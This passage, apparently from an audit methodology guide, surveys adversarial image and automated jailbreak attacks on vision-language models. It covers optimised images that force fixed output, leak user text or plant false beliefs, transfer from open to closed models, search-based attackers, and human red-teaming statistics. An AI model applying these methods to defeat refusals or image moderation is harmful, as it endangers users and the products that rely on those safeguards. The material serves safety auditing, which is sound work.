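If an image can make a model insult people, it can perhaps make it do other things. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, treated the target as any behaviour that an attacker can specify, and optimised images over a large set of ordinary user instructions so that the behaviour would appear whatever the user typed. They tried four behaviours on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2:

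- The model replies to everything with one fixed sentence chosen by the attacker.
- It copies the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker.
- It complies with harmful requests, as in an ordinary jailbreak.
- It answers questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

Instilling the false belief about the Eiffel Tower required a different kind of target, because most questions have nothing to do with the tower and their answers would provide little signal for optimising the image. The researchers instructed the model in writing to believe the claim, recorded the probabilities it then assigned to each token, and optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. The image also affected the model's answers to related questions. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber.

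| Behaviour | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaking the user's text | 80% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | 76% | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| False belief | 0% | 5% | 40% | 85% |

With an unaltered photograph, the jailbreak rate was 4% and the other rates were zero. The researchers checked the jailbreak answers by hand on 100 requests held out of the optimisation. The false-belief test used only 20 questions, so its percentages are rough. For the fixed sentence, an altered patch covering 7% of the picture succeeded 95% of the time, which matters for agents that read screenshots containing other people's adverts.

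In the jailbreak row, the success rate fell from 92% for the search within 8/255 to 64% for the unrestricted search. The unrestricted search can use every image available to the restricted one, so the drop can't mean that the model is safer against it. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the optimiser had become too good at its stand-in goal, and that the model reproduced the target text without answering the request. A white-box success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, because a better search might succeed more often.

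Text attacks had also come closer to matching images at overcoming refusals, though images still gave more precise control over the model's output. A newer text method than the one Qi and colleagues used reached a success rate of 82% on jailbreaks, against 92% for the best images. It did far worse at producing the fixed sentence (13.5%) and at leaking the user's text (0%).

Such control can be easy to overestimate. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each pair giving a model's response to a clean photograph and to an altered version. The alteration changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's chosen content. Their method passed an optimised image through a second model to hide its effect in ordinary photographs. They suspect that this step erased much of the detail, so 0.756% isn't a fair estimate for a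 direct white-box attack. Still, the gap between the two figures is a good reason to check whether the model did what the attacker wanted, as well as whether its answer changed.

### Newer models and newer attacks

Both of these attacks broke models that are now several generations old, and the original method no longer works reliably. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, ran Qi and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-VL-7B with full access to its weights. It succeeded on 1% of requests, compared with 18% when there was no attack.

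However, the model was not robust, and an auditor who had run only the 2023 method would have wrongly reported that it was very safe. On the same requests, Cui and colleagues' own attack succeeded 82% of the time, and another attack that optimises text along with the image succeeded 98% of the time. Cui and colleagues also add some text to each request, but most of the effect came from the image, since the text alone succeeded only 16% of the time.

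Rahmatullaev and colleagues had already shown that universal images could jailbreak models from 2024. They optimised a separate image for each of four open models.

| Model | No attack | One universal image |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 87.3% |

The "no attack" figures come from requests with no picture, so some of the increase might have come from adding any image. The choice of target responses also made a large difference. A version of the attack with different targets got only 20.5% on Phi-3.5-Vision. These are all fairly small open models, so the results don't show how the largest open models of late 2026 would fare.

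### Access and computing power

Outside auditors can run a gradient attack without receiving a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure they like on the developer's system but can't copy the model. This would be enough for every attack in this section, and it suits a developer that plans to keep its weights private.

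Attacking a model of moderate size requires modest computing resources. Qi and colleagues ran each attack on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Bailey and colleagues used the same kind of processor for up to 12 hours per image on the fixed-sentence attack. Memory is usually the constraint. At two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes, which leaves room for the intermediate results that a gradient calculation has to store. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would take up 62 gigabytes and leave much less room. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such processors to load. The attack never updates the weights, so it needs less memory than retraining the whole model.

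When memory is limited, auditors can estimate how the loss changes without computing a gradient. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports an 83% success rate on InstructBLIP using much less memory. InstructBLIP dates from 2023, so the result shows that the approach can work but is weak evidence of how well it works on current models.

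### What a success means for an open-weight release

For an open-weight model, this test closely resembles a real attack. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of openness, because red teams can use the same public tools as an adversary. If the auditors find a universal image in a day on one processor, so can anyone who downloads the model. Only one person has to make the image, which, as Qi and colleagues note, can then spread over the internet to people with no technical knowledge.

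Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can cause many products built on it to fail in related ways. Small companies may be especially vulnerable. In tests reported by Zimmerman (2026) in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2, a small open VLM. The researchers say that small businesses often use models of this size for tasks such as accounting and customer service. The effect depends heavily on the attack, since Liu and Lao detected no effect on BLIP-2 in any of 2,205 pairs of answers.

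An open-weight release needs separate tampering tests, whatever the image attacks show. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid protections against harmful retraining. But developers have rarely reported tampering tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful retraining before release.

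### Why the result may overstate the risk for a hosted product

An outsider without the weights can optimise an image on a different model and hope it also works on the product. This is harder, and the next section covers it.

The product may also alter the image before the model receives it. Many services resize or compress uploads, which can disrupt an optimised pattern that depends on exact pixel values. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen-VL when the images reached the model unaltered. JPEG compression and blurring reduced the success rate to a low level, resizing and cropping reduced it noticeably, and mild noise had little effect. Qi and colleagues used an image generator to clean their adversarial images, which brought MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs close to the normal level in most cases.

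Neither result shows that image processing is a dependable defence, because the attackers hadn't prepared for it. Bailey and colleagues found that patches optimised to work anywhere in a picture still worked after heavy compression and noise, though they weren't designed to. An attacker who knows how a service processes images can include those steps in the optimisation.

The product's classifiers are another obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) predicts that input classifiers will make such attacks much less successful but will not stop them all. Auditors with deeper access can test the filters and the model separately, which Casper and colleagues note is impossible from outside. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box test results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

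The simplest check is to upload the white-box image to the full product and run the same requests. Suppose the image succeeds on 80% of requests with the bare model and on 5% with the product. The 5% measures only this image against the current safeguards, and an attacker who optimised an image with those safeguards in mind might succeed more often.

The white-box result applies much more directly to the hosted service if it runs on a public open-weight model. Only the company's image processing and filters can then make the attack succeed less often than it did on the bare model.

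## Testing a closed model with images optimised on an open one

An outside auditor who can't compute gradients on a hosted model (the target) can download an open VLM (the surrogate), optimise an image on it, and upload the image to the target. Outside attackers can do the same, so the test is realistic. It also needs few queries to the target, because the optimisation runs on the auditor's own hardware. However, the image may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

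### Across requests and across models

A universal attack works on many requests, but it may not transfer to models other than the surrogate. For example, an image might get harmful answers to 90 of 100 new requests on the surrogate but only 3 of 100 on the target. FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request into the picture, works on many models but isn't universal, because each request needs its own picture.

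Auditors have to keep some requests and some models out of the optimisation. They can then test whether an image works on new requests (universality) and on new models (transferability). An image with both properties would be especially dangerous, because one person could make it on an open model and anyone could then use it against closed products.

### A large search that found almost no transfer

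In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a public suite of models that combine different vision encoders and language models. The researchers built 18 more by pairing six language models with three choices of vision encoder.

The researchers first optimised images on 30 of the models, one model at a time. They varied the vision encoder, the language model, whether the language model had safety training, the starting image (random noise or a photograph) and the set of harmful requests and answers used as targets. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful each answer was. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on within about 500 optimisation steps. None transferred to any other model, even one with the same vision encoder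 or the same language model.

Optimising an attack on several image classifiers at once often helps it transfer to others, so the researchers tried the same approach with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on new requests, but none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

The researchers then tested transfer between nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. The attacked model scored about 87.5%, which is the judge's harmfulness score rescaled to a percentage, not an attack success rate.

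| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, with extra training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 40%, up from about 30% |
| Same starting weights, but with the connecting layer trained by itself first | No transfer |

Finally, they took nine of these near-identical models, left one out as the target, and optimised an image on the other eight. The target's score came close to the maximum, except when the target was the model whose connecting layer had been trained separately.

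Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the connecting layer for that reason. They also conjecture that the large number of possible images, which helps an attacker who has gradients, gives the optimiser so much freedom that it can jailbreak eight models at once without finding a weakness that other models share. GCG, a well-known text attack that did transfer to closed models, had far fewer possible inputs to choose from.

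Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that transferable images may exist and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They also disputed an earlier claim of success by Niu and colleagues, who had counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal. Niu and colleagues hadn't reported how often the models gave such answers without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the supposedly jailbroken models the same request with no image, it produced almost the same answer.

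### Why an image might fit only one model

Some of the same researchers later proposed a fuller explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input. Two models can behave alike while representing the same input differently, so a change to the input may affect both, while a change to one model's internal representation does not transfer to the other.

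Their simplest example has two models that compute exactly the same output. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H numbers and multiplies it by weights w. The second does the same after a random rotation Q of the vector, with its weights rotated to match. Any change to x affects both models equally. But suppose an attacker finds the push δ to the first model's vector that does the most damage and applies the same push to the second. The share of the damage that carries over is

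R = w · (Qδ) / (w · δ)

R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)), or 1.2% when H = 4,096. A push that strongly affects the first model therefore has almost no effect on the second.

Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks don't transfer as other input attacks do because the language model inside a VLM takes text as its input, while an image acts more like a change to its internal representations. They attribute this to the connecting layer, which translates images differently in each VLM. They found no pair of VLMs with similar representations of the same pictures just after that layer. When they skipped the layer and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks also transferred between these VLMs, though success on a new model ranged from 0% to 100%. The theory fits the failed transfers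 well, but the researchers tested only VLMs with separate vision encoders, and real models differ by more than the rotation the theory assumes.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that the images were also fragile. On LLaVA-1.5, tiny changes to the pixels or the model's weights were enough to break an attack, and switching to a different model is effectively a large change of weights. The attacks depended heavily on the model's early layers and, later in the optimisation, on fine pixel detail with little visual meaning. Running the optimiser for longer can therefore produce an image that works better on the surrogate but is less useful for testing other models.

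### UltraBreak

Cui and colleagues designed UltraBreak, which jailbroke Qwen2-VL-7B in their white-box test, to transfer from a single surrogate model. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, which they trace to two practices.

Earlier attacks pushed the model towards one exact sequence of words, though many other answers would have been just as harmful. Demanding particular words also made the loss change erratically from one image to the next. UltraBreak instead rewards output that is close in meaning to the target. It also favours smooth patterns that keep working when the image is moved, turned or resized, whereas earlier attacks let the optimiser use any pixel pattern that worked. The resulting images contain shapes resembling letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these transfer to other models because most VLMs learn to read text in pictures.

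They tested each change separately on SafeBench, a public set of harmful requests:

| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Average of four other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Added text but no image | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| Looser target only | 89.8% | 52.0% |
| Robust patterns only | 72.4% | 55.8% |
| Both changes | 81.6% | 71.8% |

The second row shows the overfitting clearly. Without any restriction on the pixels, the image did best on the surrogate and much worse elsewhere.

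The main comparison used six open models, including the surrogate. The next table gives average success rates on the other five. The second column is for the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues, and the third is for the attack that optimises text along with the image.

| Request set | No attack | 2023 image | Image and text | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.6% | 41.5% | 20.0% | 71.0% |
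| AdvBench | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 58.5% |

The earlier attacks did no better overall than sending the request with no attack, which is consistent with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. UltraBreak did much better, so a single surrogate can be enough for transfer between open models of moderate size. However, FigStep averaged 66.5% on SafeBench without any optimisation, and it beat UltraBreak on two of the five models. One of the five, a version of LLaVA, answered 80% of the SafeBench requests with no attack and 92% with UltraBreak's added text alone. Adding the image lowered this to 88%, so the high rate on this model was not due to the image.

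### Small commercial models and frontier ones

Cui and colleagues also tried the image on five commercial models:

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The first three are small, cheap models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 50 requests, so each gain is five to seven extra successes. The researchers also removed the most harmful requests, partly to avoid a ban from the providers.

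On the two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image had little effect or made harmful answers rarer. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between those models and the surrogate. In a separate test on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target, which supports their explanation. But the two larger models may also have had better safety training, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of size.

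Lin and colleagues had similar trouble with closed models, even with up to 100 different images per request. Their improved attack succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests with GPT-5, 1% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% to 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the request set. It succeeded on 28% to 92% of requests with three older open models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer in a later test, reported in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. In September and October 2026, they built images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their attack searches for a continuous path of working images instead of a single one. It succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep.

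These results are the best evidence so far that images built on a small open model can jailbreak large closed ones, but they probably overstate what a surrogate can do alone. The transfer method uses small classifiers trained on the target's responses to earlier attacks, so it needs queries to the target as well as a surrogate. On closed models, the researchers compared their attack only with FigStep, so it is unclear how often the models would have answered the plain requests. Some of the highest success rates were for financial advice (59.8% on GPT-5.6 and 65.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro), a category that Cui and colleagues had dropped from SafeBench because its harmfulness may depend on the model. The researchers used GPT-6 as their judge, so GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's latest model.

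The choice of surrogate may matter as much as the attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' attack with Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, and it succeeded 66% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma 3. When Lin and colleagues used the older LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded at most 28% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 10% on Llama 3.2 Vision. The two studies also used different targets, requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

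### Changing what a model sees

Images transfer much better when the attacker wants the model to misreport a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used open vision encoders as surrogates to alter one picture so that models would describe a second one instead. The attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the second. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. The attack did not have to overcome a refusal, so these figures do not directly measure how well jailbreaks transfer.

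These images passed through ten different models, which casts some doubt on the idea that an image can't survive a new connecting layer. A possible reason is that useful models have to recognise a market or a dog in roughly the same way, but the same meaningless pattern needn't weaken refusals in all of them.

For some products, misreading an image is itself a safety failure. Nie and colleagues asked models to flag unsafe images, as a content moderator would. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. An auditor of a product that screens images should therefore run this kind of transfer test even if jailbreak images have failed on the same model.

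Surrogates can also help to produce attacks that rely less on optimised pixels. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released 47,524 attacks generated on six open VLMs. Many of the attacks use readable text, flowcharts or combinations of ordinary pictures. They then ran attacks from the set on six closed models and, after early trials, concentrated on the surrogates whose attacks transferred best. A real attacker would do that too, but an auditor who does it should say so, because the resulting success rate describes the best surrogates rather than a typical one. A published set becomes less useful for audits once developers can train on it.

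### How much a failed transfer tells an auditor

If an image optimised on an open model gets usable harmful help from the closed target, the target has failed, however the auditor made the image. The auditor still needs to test the same request without the image before attributing the failure to it.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every VLM they attacked with access to its weights, but images optimised on other models almost never worked. An auditor who relied on those images would have wrongly passed nearly every model.

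Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that a target is vulnerable to some adversarial image or that it isn't. If the auditor's images transfer to only 5% of vulnerable models, a failure lowers the probability of vulnerability from 50% to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

If the images transfer to 60% of vulnerable models, a failed attack lowers the probability that the closed model is vulnerable to about 29%. The auditor therefore needs to know how well the images transfer, and can test this on several open models that weren't used as surrogates. If the images fail on all of those too, their failure on the closed model is almost no evidence about whether it is vulnerable. The auditor makes further checks on failed attacks later in the audit.

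### When auditors need gradients or a staging model

A surrogate test is enough to show what outsiders can do now with a particular attack, but it can't support a claim that the model resists adversarial images. If the release decision depends on that claim, the developer should let the auditors use the model's gradients on its own servers. A developer that won't allow this could run the auditors' optimisation itself and return the images and the model's answers.

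Gradients also matter when attackers may be able to get a close relative of the target. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps only its own version private, the original could be a very good surrogate, given how well images transferred between near-identical VLMs. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern in text models, where attacks on internal representations transferred consistently between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model but mostly failed between unrelated models. The developer should at least tell the auditors which model it started from, since an outsider might guess it.

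A staging model is a private copy of the release candidate that runs on the developer's servers. It suits auditors who need to send more queries than the public product allows or to test the model without its filters. If they cannot access its gradients, they must still rely on surrogate models or on attacks that only query the model.

The staging model should have exactly the weights the developer plans to release. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, ordinary further training made an image lose most of its effect, although nobody had tried to make the model safer. If an image works on an early version and fails on the final one, the auditors should optimise a new image on the final version before they credit the developer with a fix.

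## Automated and human attackers that only query the model

If auditors can't use the target model's gradients, and attack images made on a surrogate model don't transfer, they can query the target directly and use each answer to decide what to try next. Anyone with an account can do the same, so for a hosted product this is often the closest match to a real attack. It takes many more queries than a transfer test, and the result depends on the skill of the person or program running the attack.

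### The search loop

Most automated attackers repeat four steps for each base request:

1. An attacker model, usually a language model or a VLM, proposes some text and a picture. An image generator or editor makes the picture.
2. The program sends both to the target and records the answer.
3. A judge scores the answer, for example from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.
4. If the score is high enough, the program saves the attempt and stops. Otherwise the attacker model revises the attempt or switches to another strategy, until the budget runs out.

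The score guides the search as the gradient does in a white-box attack, but it carries far less information because it is a single number for the whole attempt. The attacker model partly makes up for this by also using the target's answer, since a refusal and a misunderstood picture require different changes.

The judge's mistakes matter more here than in a fixed test, because a program that keeps revising until the judge records a success will sometimes stop at a harmless answer that the judge has misclassified. This makes a human check of a sample especially important. *FERRET* (2026) describes an automated attacker that holds conversations using text and images. Human labels on 1,000 of its examples gave a success rate of 27.4%, in line with the automated result.

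### Refining one idea or trying many

An attacker with 20 attempts can revise one idea 19 times, try 20 unrelated ideas, or do something in between. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on MiniGPT-4. The attacker VLM starts several separate streams, each with a new idea, and revises each stream's text and picture after seeing the target's last answer. The target sees only the current attempt. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and checked the answers by hand.

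| Attempts per stream | 1 stream | 3 streams | 5 streams | 7 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

With three attempts in total, revising one idea succeeded about as often (68%) as trying three different ideas (64%). With more attempts, trying more ideas seems to have worked better than revising them. Seven ideas tried once each succeeded on 85% of requests, while three ideas tried up to three times each succeeded on 80%, despite using up to two more attempts. A difference of a few points on 100 requests could be chance, but an unsuitable idea may well be hard to rescue through revision.

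The full search, with up to 21 attempts per request, succeeded on 94% of requests, matching the best white-box attack in the comparison. It needed an average of 5.34 queries per success. However, MiniGPT-4 is a weak model from 2023 that answered 35% of the requests with no attack, and IDEATOR's first attempt succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of the rise to 94% came from having more attempts, so a fairer baseline would also give the plain request 21 attempts.

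When transferred to three other old models, the finished attacks succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, compared with 7% to 16% for the plain requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that noise-like images optimised on one model almost never transferred to others. IDEATOR's pictures, however, have recognisable content that other models can also interpret.

Wang and colleagues then turned IDEATOR's successful attacks into a fixed benchmark of 3,654 cases and ran it on 11 models, using the versions available in February 2025. On the harder part of the benchmark, the attack success rate was 72.2% for GPT-4o mini, 46.3% for GPT-4o and 19.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4o mini, because the researchers built the harder cases by attacking that model and kept only the ones that worked. A search aimed at Claude 3.5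 Sonnet might have found more failures in it.

### Searching over strategies

Two later systems searched for attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly, and both broke it much more easily. They also record which strategies worked on earlier requests, whereas IDEATOR's streams all start without such a record.

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a language model to arrange attack strategies in a tree, with broad categories as branches and specific strategies as leaves. The program tries each strategy on 50 requests. It then rewrites the most successful strategy that meets a minimum success rate and has revisions left, to address that strategy's most common type of failure. If no strategy qualifies, the program invents one that differs from those in the tree. The minimum falls as the tree grows, so the search explores new strategies at first and later concentrates on improving existing ones.

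TreeTeaming succeeded on 87.6% of 500 SafeBench requests against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It beat every other attack in the comparison on 11 of 12 models. But it could use up to 15 strategies with up to five attempts each, while most of the fixed attacks got five attempts at a single strategy. The extra attempts probably explain part of its lead.

The tree seems to help. When the researchers replaced it with a flat list of strategies under the same limits, success fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, but by only two to four points on two open models. According to Li and colleagues, new strategies in the flat list tended to be minor variations on old ones. Using a stronger model to build the test cases also raised success on Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, from 76.4% to 89.8%. An audit that relies on a weak attacker model can therefore make the target look safer than it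 is.

Strategies also transferred between models better than finished test cases. Test cases built for the small Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on GPT-4o 29.4% of the time. When the program reused just the strategies and built new test cases for GPT-4o, they succeeded 82.8% of the time. Reusing strategies also cut the average time to test a model from 11.75 hours to 6.82. Auditors who test one model after another can save time by keeping a private library of strategies.

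Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, took a different approach. Their attacking agent has 17 attack algorithms, which it can run in sequence or combine, with up to 30 turns per request. Automated attackers often fall back on the same few tricks, so the agent's memory is a grid with one slot for each pairing of a risk category and a strategy. Each slot keeps only the most harmful attempt so far, which stops one successful strategy from filling the memory. On the i-th request, the agent ignores the memory with probability

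εᵢ = ε_low + (ε_high − ε_low) · e^(−λ(i − 1))

and otherwise looks up attempts on similar requests. Suppose the auditors set ε_high to 80%, ε_low to 20% and λ to 0.5. The agent would then start afresh with a probability of 80% on the first request, 28% on the fifth and 21% on the tenth. It never stops exploring completely, because the best strategy for past requests may not suit the next one.

ARMS scored 93.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet using StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests. The next best attack scored 57.7%, and the unmodified requests scored zero. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMS scored 95.2%. When Chen and colleagues instead ran every strategy separately on each request and kept the best result, the score was 84.0%. Combining strategies therefore seems to find failures that no single strategy does, although ARMS may also have had more attempts.

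These percentages are average harm scores, so 93.3% doesn't mean that 93.3% of the requests succeeded. In three other tests based on regulations and security guidelines, the researchers measured success rates, counting only answers with the highest harm score as successes. Even so, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini as the judge raised one of those rates from 76.9% to 100%.

The researchers used ARMS to build a dataset of 30,000 attacks across 51 risk categories, partly for safety fine-tuning. That category count is sometimes attributed to ARMS itself. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are broken down into 45 categories, and ARMS scored at least 90% in 32 of them. Most of the categories contained only five requests, so the individual scores are rough.

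All three systems have results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | IDEATOR's benchmark | TreeTeaming | ARMS on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the model tested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts per request | Three fixed cases | Up to 15 strategies, five attempts each | Up to 30 turns |
| What the percentage measures | Successful cases | Successful attacks | Average harm score |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 87.6% | 93.1% |
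| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.7% | 61.6% | 79.8% |

The requests, judges and measures all differ, so the table can't show that ARMS is a better attacker than TreeTeaming. But the gap between the fixed benchmark and the two searches is large enough to suggest that tailoring an attack to the target matters, especially for the model that looked safest on the benchmark.

### Many attacks under the same conditions

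*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made attacks easier to compare by putting 37 methods into one program. The study ran the 35 black-box methods with the same set of requests and the same judge, which counted only full compliance as a success. It tested 20 models, but used the nine attacks that involve images on only ten of them.

The next table gives success rates for some of these attacks on three commercial models. JOOD and MML disguise the harmful request partly through the image. X-Teaming and EvoSynth use only text and have several language models work together on an attack.

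| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (image) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| IDEATOR (image) | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% |
| MML (image) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% |
| JOOD (image) | 65.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| X-Teaming (text) | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| EvoSynth (text) | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of nine image attacks | 14.9% | 19.2% | 30.8% |
| Average of all 35 attacks | 22.9% | 13.4% | 33.3% |

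These results are much more recent than IDEATOR's original ones, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. They show that its method still worked on some models long after MiniGPT-4 had become obsolete. The success rate fell from 73.0% on GPT-5.1 to 31.5% on GPT-5.2. FigStep, which had worked about as well as optimised images on older open models, had almost stopped working.

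A different image attack was most successful against each of the three models. An auditor who had tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with IDEATOR alone would have recorded a 17% success rate and missed an attack that succeeded 75% of the time. Averages also depend on which attacks are included. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks safer than GPT-5.2 across all 35 attacks but less safe across the nine that use images. Neither average estimates the success rate of a real attacker, who would drop the attacks that fail.

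Text attacks also belong in the audit of a VLM. On GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, EvoSynth did better than any image attack, so testing only image attacks would have missed the easiest way to break either model.

### Attacks written by people

People can think of situations that an attacker model wouldn't generate, but their time is expensive, and few studies have used human-written attacks on a large scale. In one that did, 26 professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same prompts.

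The researchers sent all the prompts to four models and later to their successors. Annotators rated the harm of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings. The first three columns of figures below are attack success rates, and the last is the share of ratings in the two most harmful categories.

| Model | All prompts | With image | Text only | Very or extremely harmful |
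|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 30% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 26% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 5% | 12% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 19% | 20% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 63% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | 60% | 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 47% | 31% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% | 33% | 18.2% |

Between the two generations, the overall attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude. It fell by 7 points for Mistral's Pixtral and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen. Pixtral was still the easiest family to break, and Claude the hardest. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the direction of change is now more informative than the rates.

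The rise for GPT is less alarming than it looks. The success rates closely match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so they appear to include mild harm. The share of very or extremely harmful ratings fell from 9.4% for GPT-4o to 5.5% for GPT-5. Stock refusals also fell, from 62.8% of ratings to 0.4%. GPT-5 usually gave a harmless answer instead, but a model that engages with a request may have more opportunities to say something slightly harmful. For Claude, both the success rate and the share of very or extremely harmful ratings rose.

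The whole increase for GPT came from prompts with images, while the text-only rate fell by 4 points. A developer that tested only text would have concluded that the new model was safer. However, the first-phase figures are not entirely reliable, because the same study elsewhere gives GPT-4o's success rates as 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which would mean that the text-only rate rose sharply. The annotators also changed between phases, which could have affected the borderline ratings.

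The study probably understates what skilled people can do. The red teamers wrote the same fixed set of prompts for every model, and each prompt got a single turn, so they couldn't revise a prompt after seeing a refusal. Automated attackers rely on that kind of feedback, and human testers in an audit should have it too.

### Choosing a mix of attacks

Trying every attack on every request would be the most thorough approach, but *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) notes that this is likely to be too expensive for red teams as well as ordinary attackers. Some attacks also use many tokens but rarely succeed. In the OpenRT tests on GPT-5.2, one text attack made 9,705 calls to language models and used 9.4 million tokens, yet succeeded on only 11% of requests. Several simpler attacks used less than 0.2 million tokens each.

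A cheap alternative is to try every attack on a few requests and use the winner for the rest. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* gives an example in which an unlucky order of requests makes this method choose the wrong attack. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, avoid committing so early. One standard version chooses the attack with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

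where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number that used this attack. Suppose that after 100 attempts, attack A has succeeded 30 times out of 80 and attack B 5 times out of 20. A's value is 0.375 + 0.339 = 0.71, and B's is 0.25 + 0.679 = 0.93. The algorithm tries B next, because 20 attempts are too few to rule it out. If B keeps failing, its bonus shrinks and A takes over.

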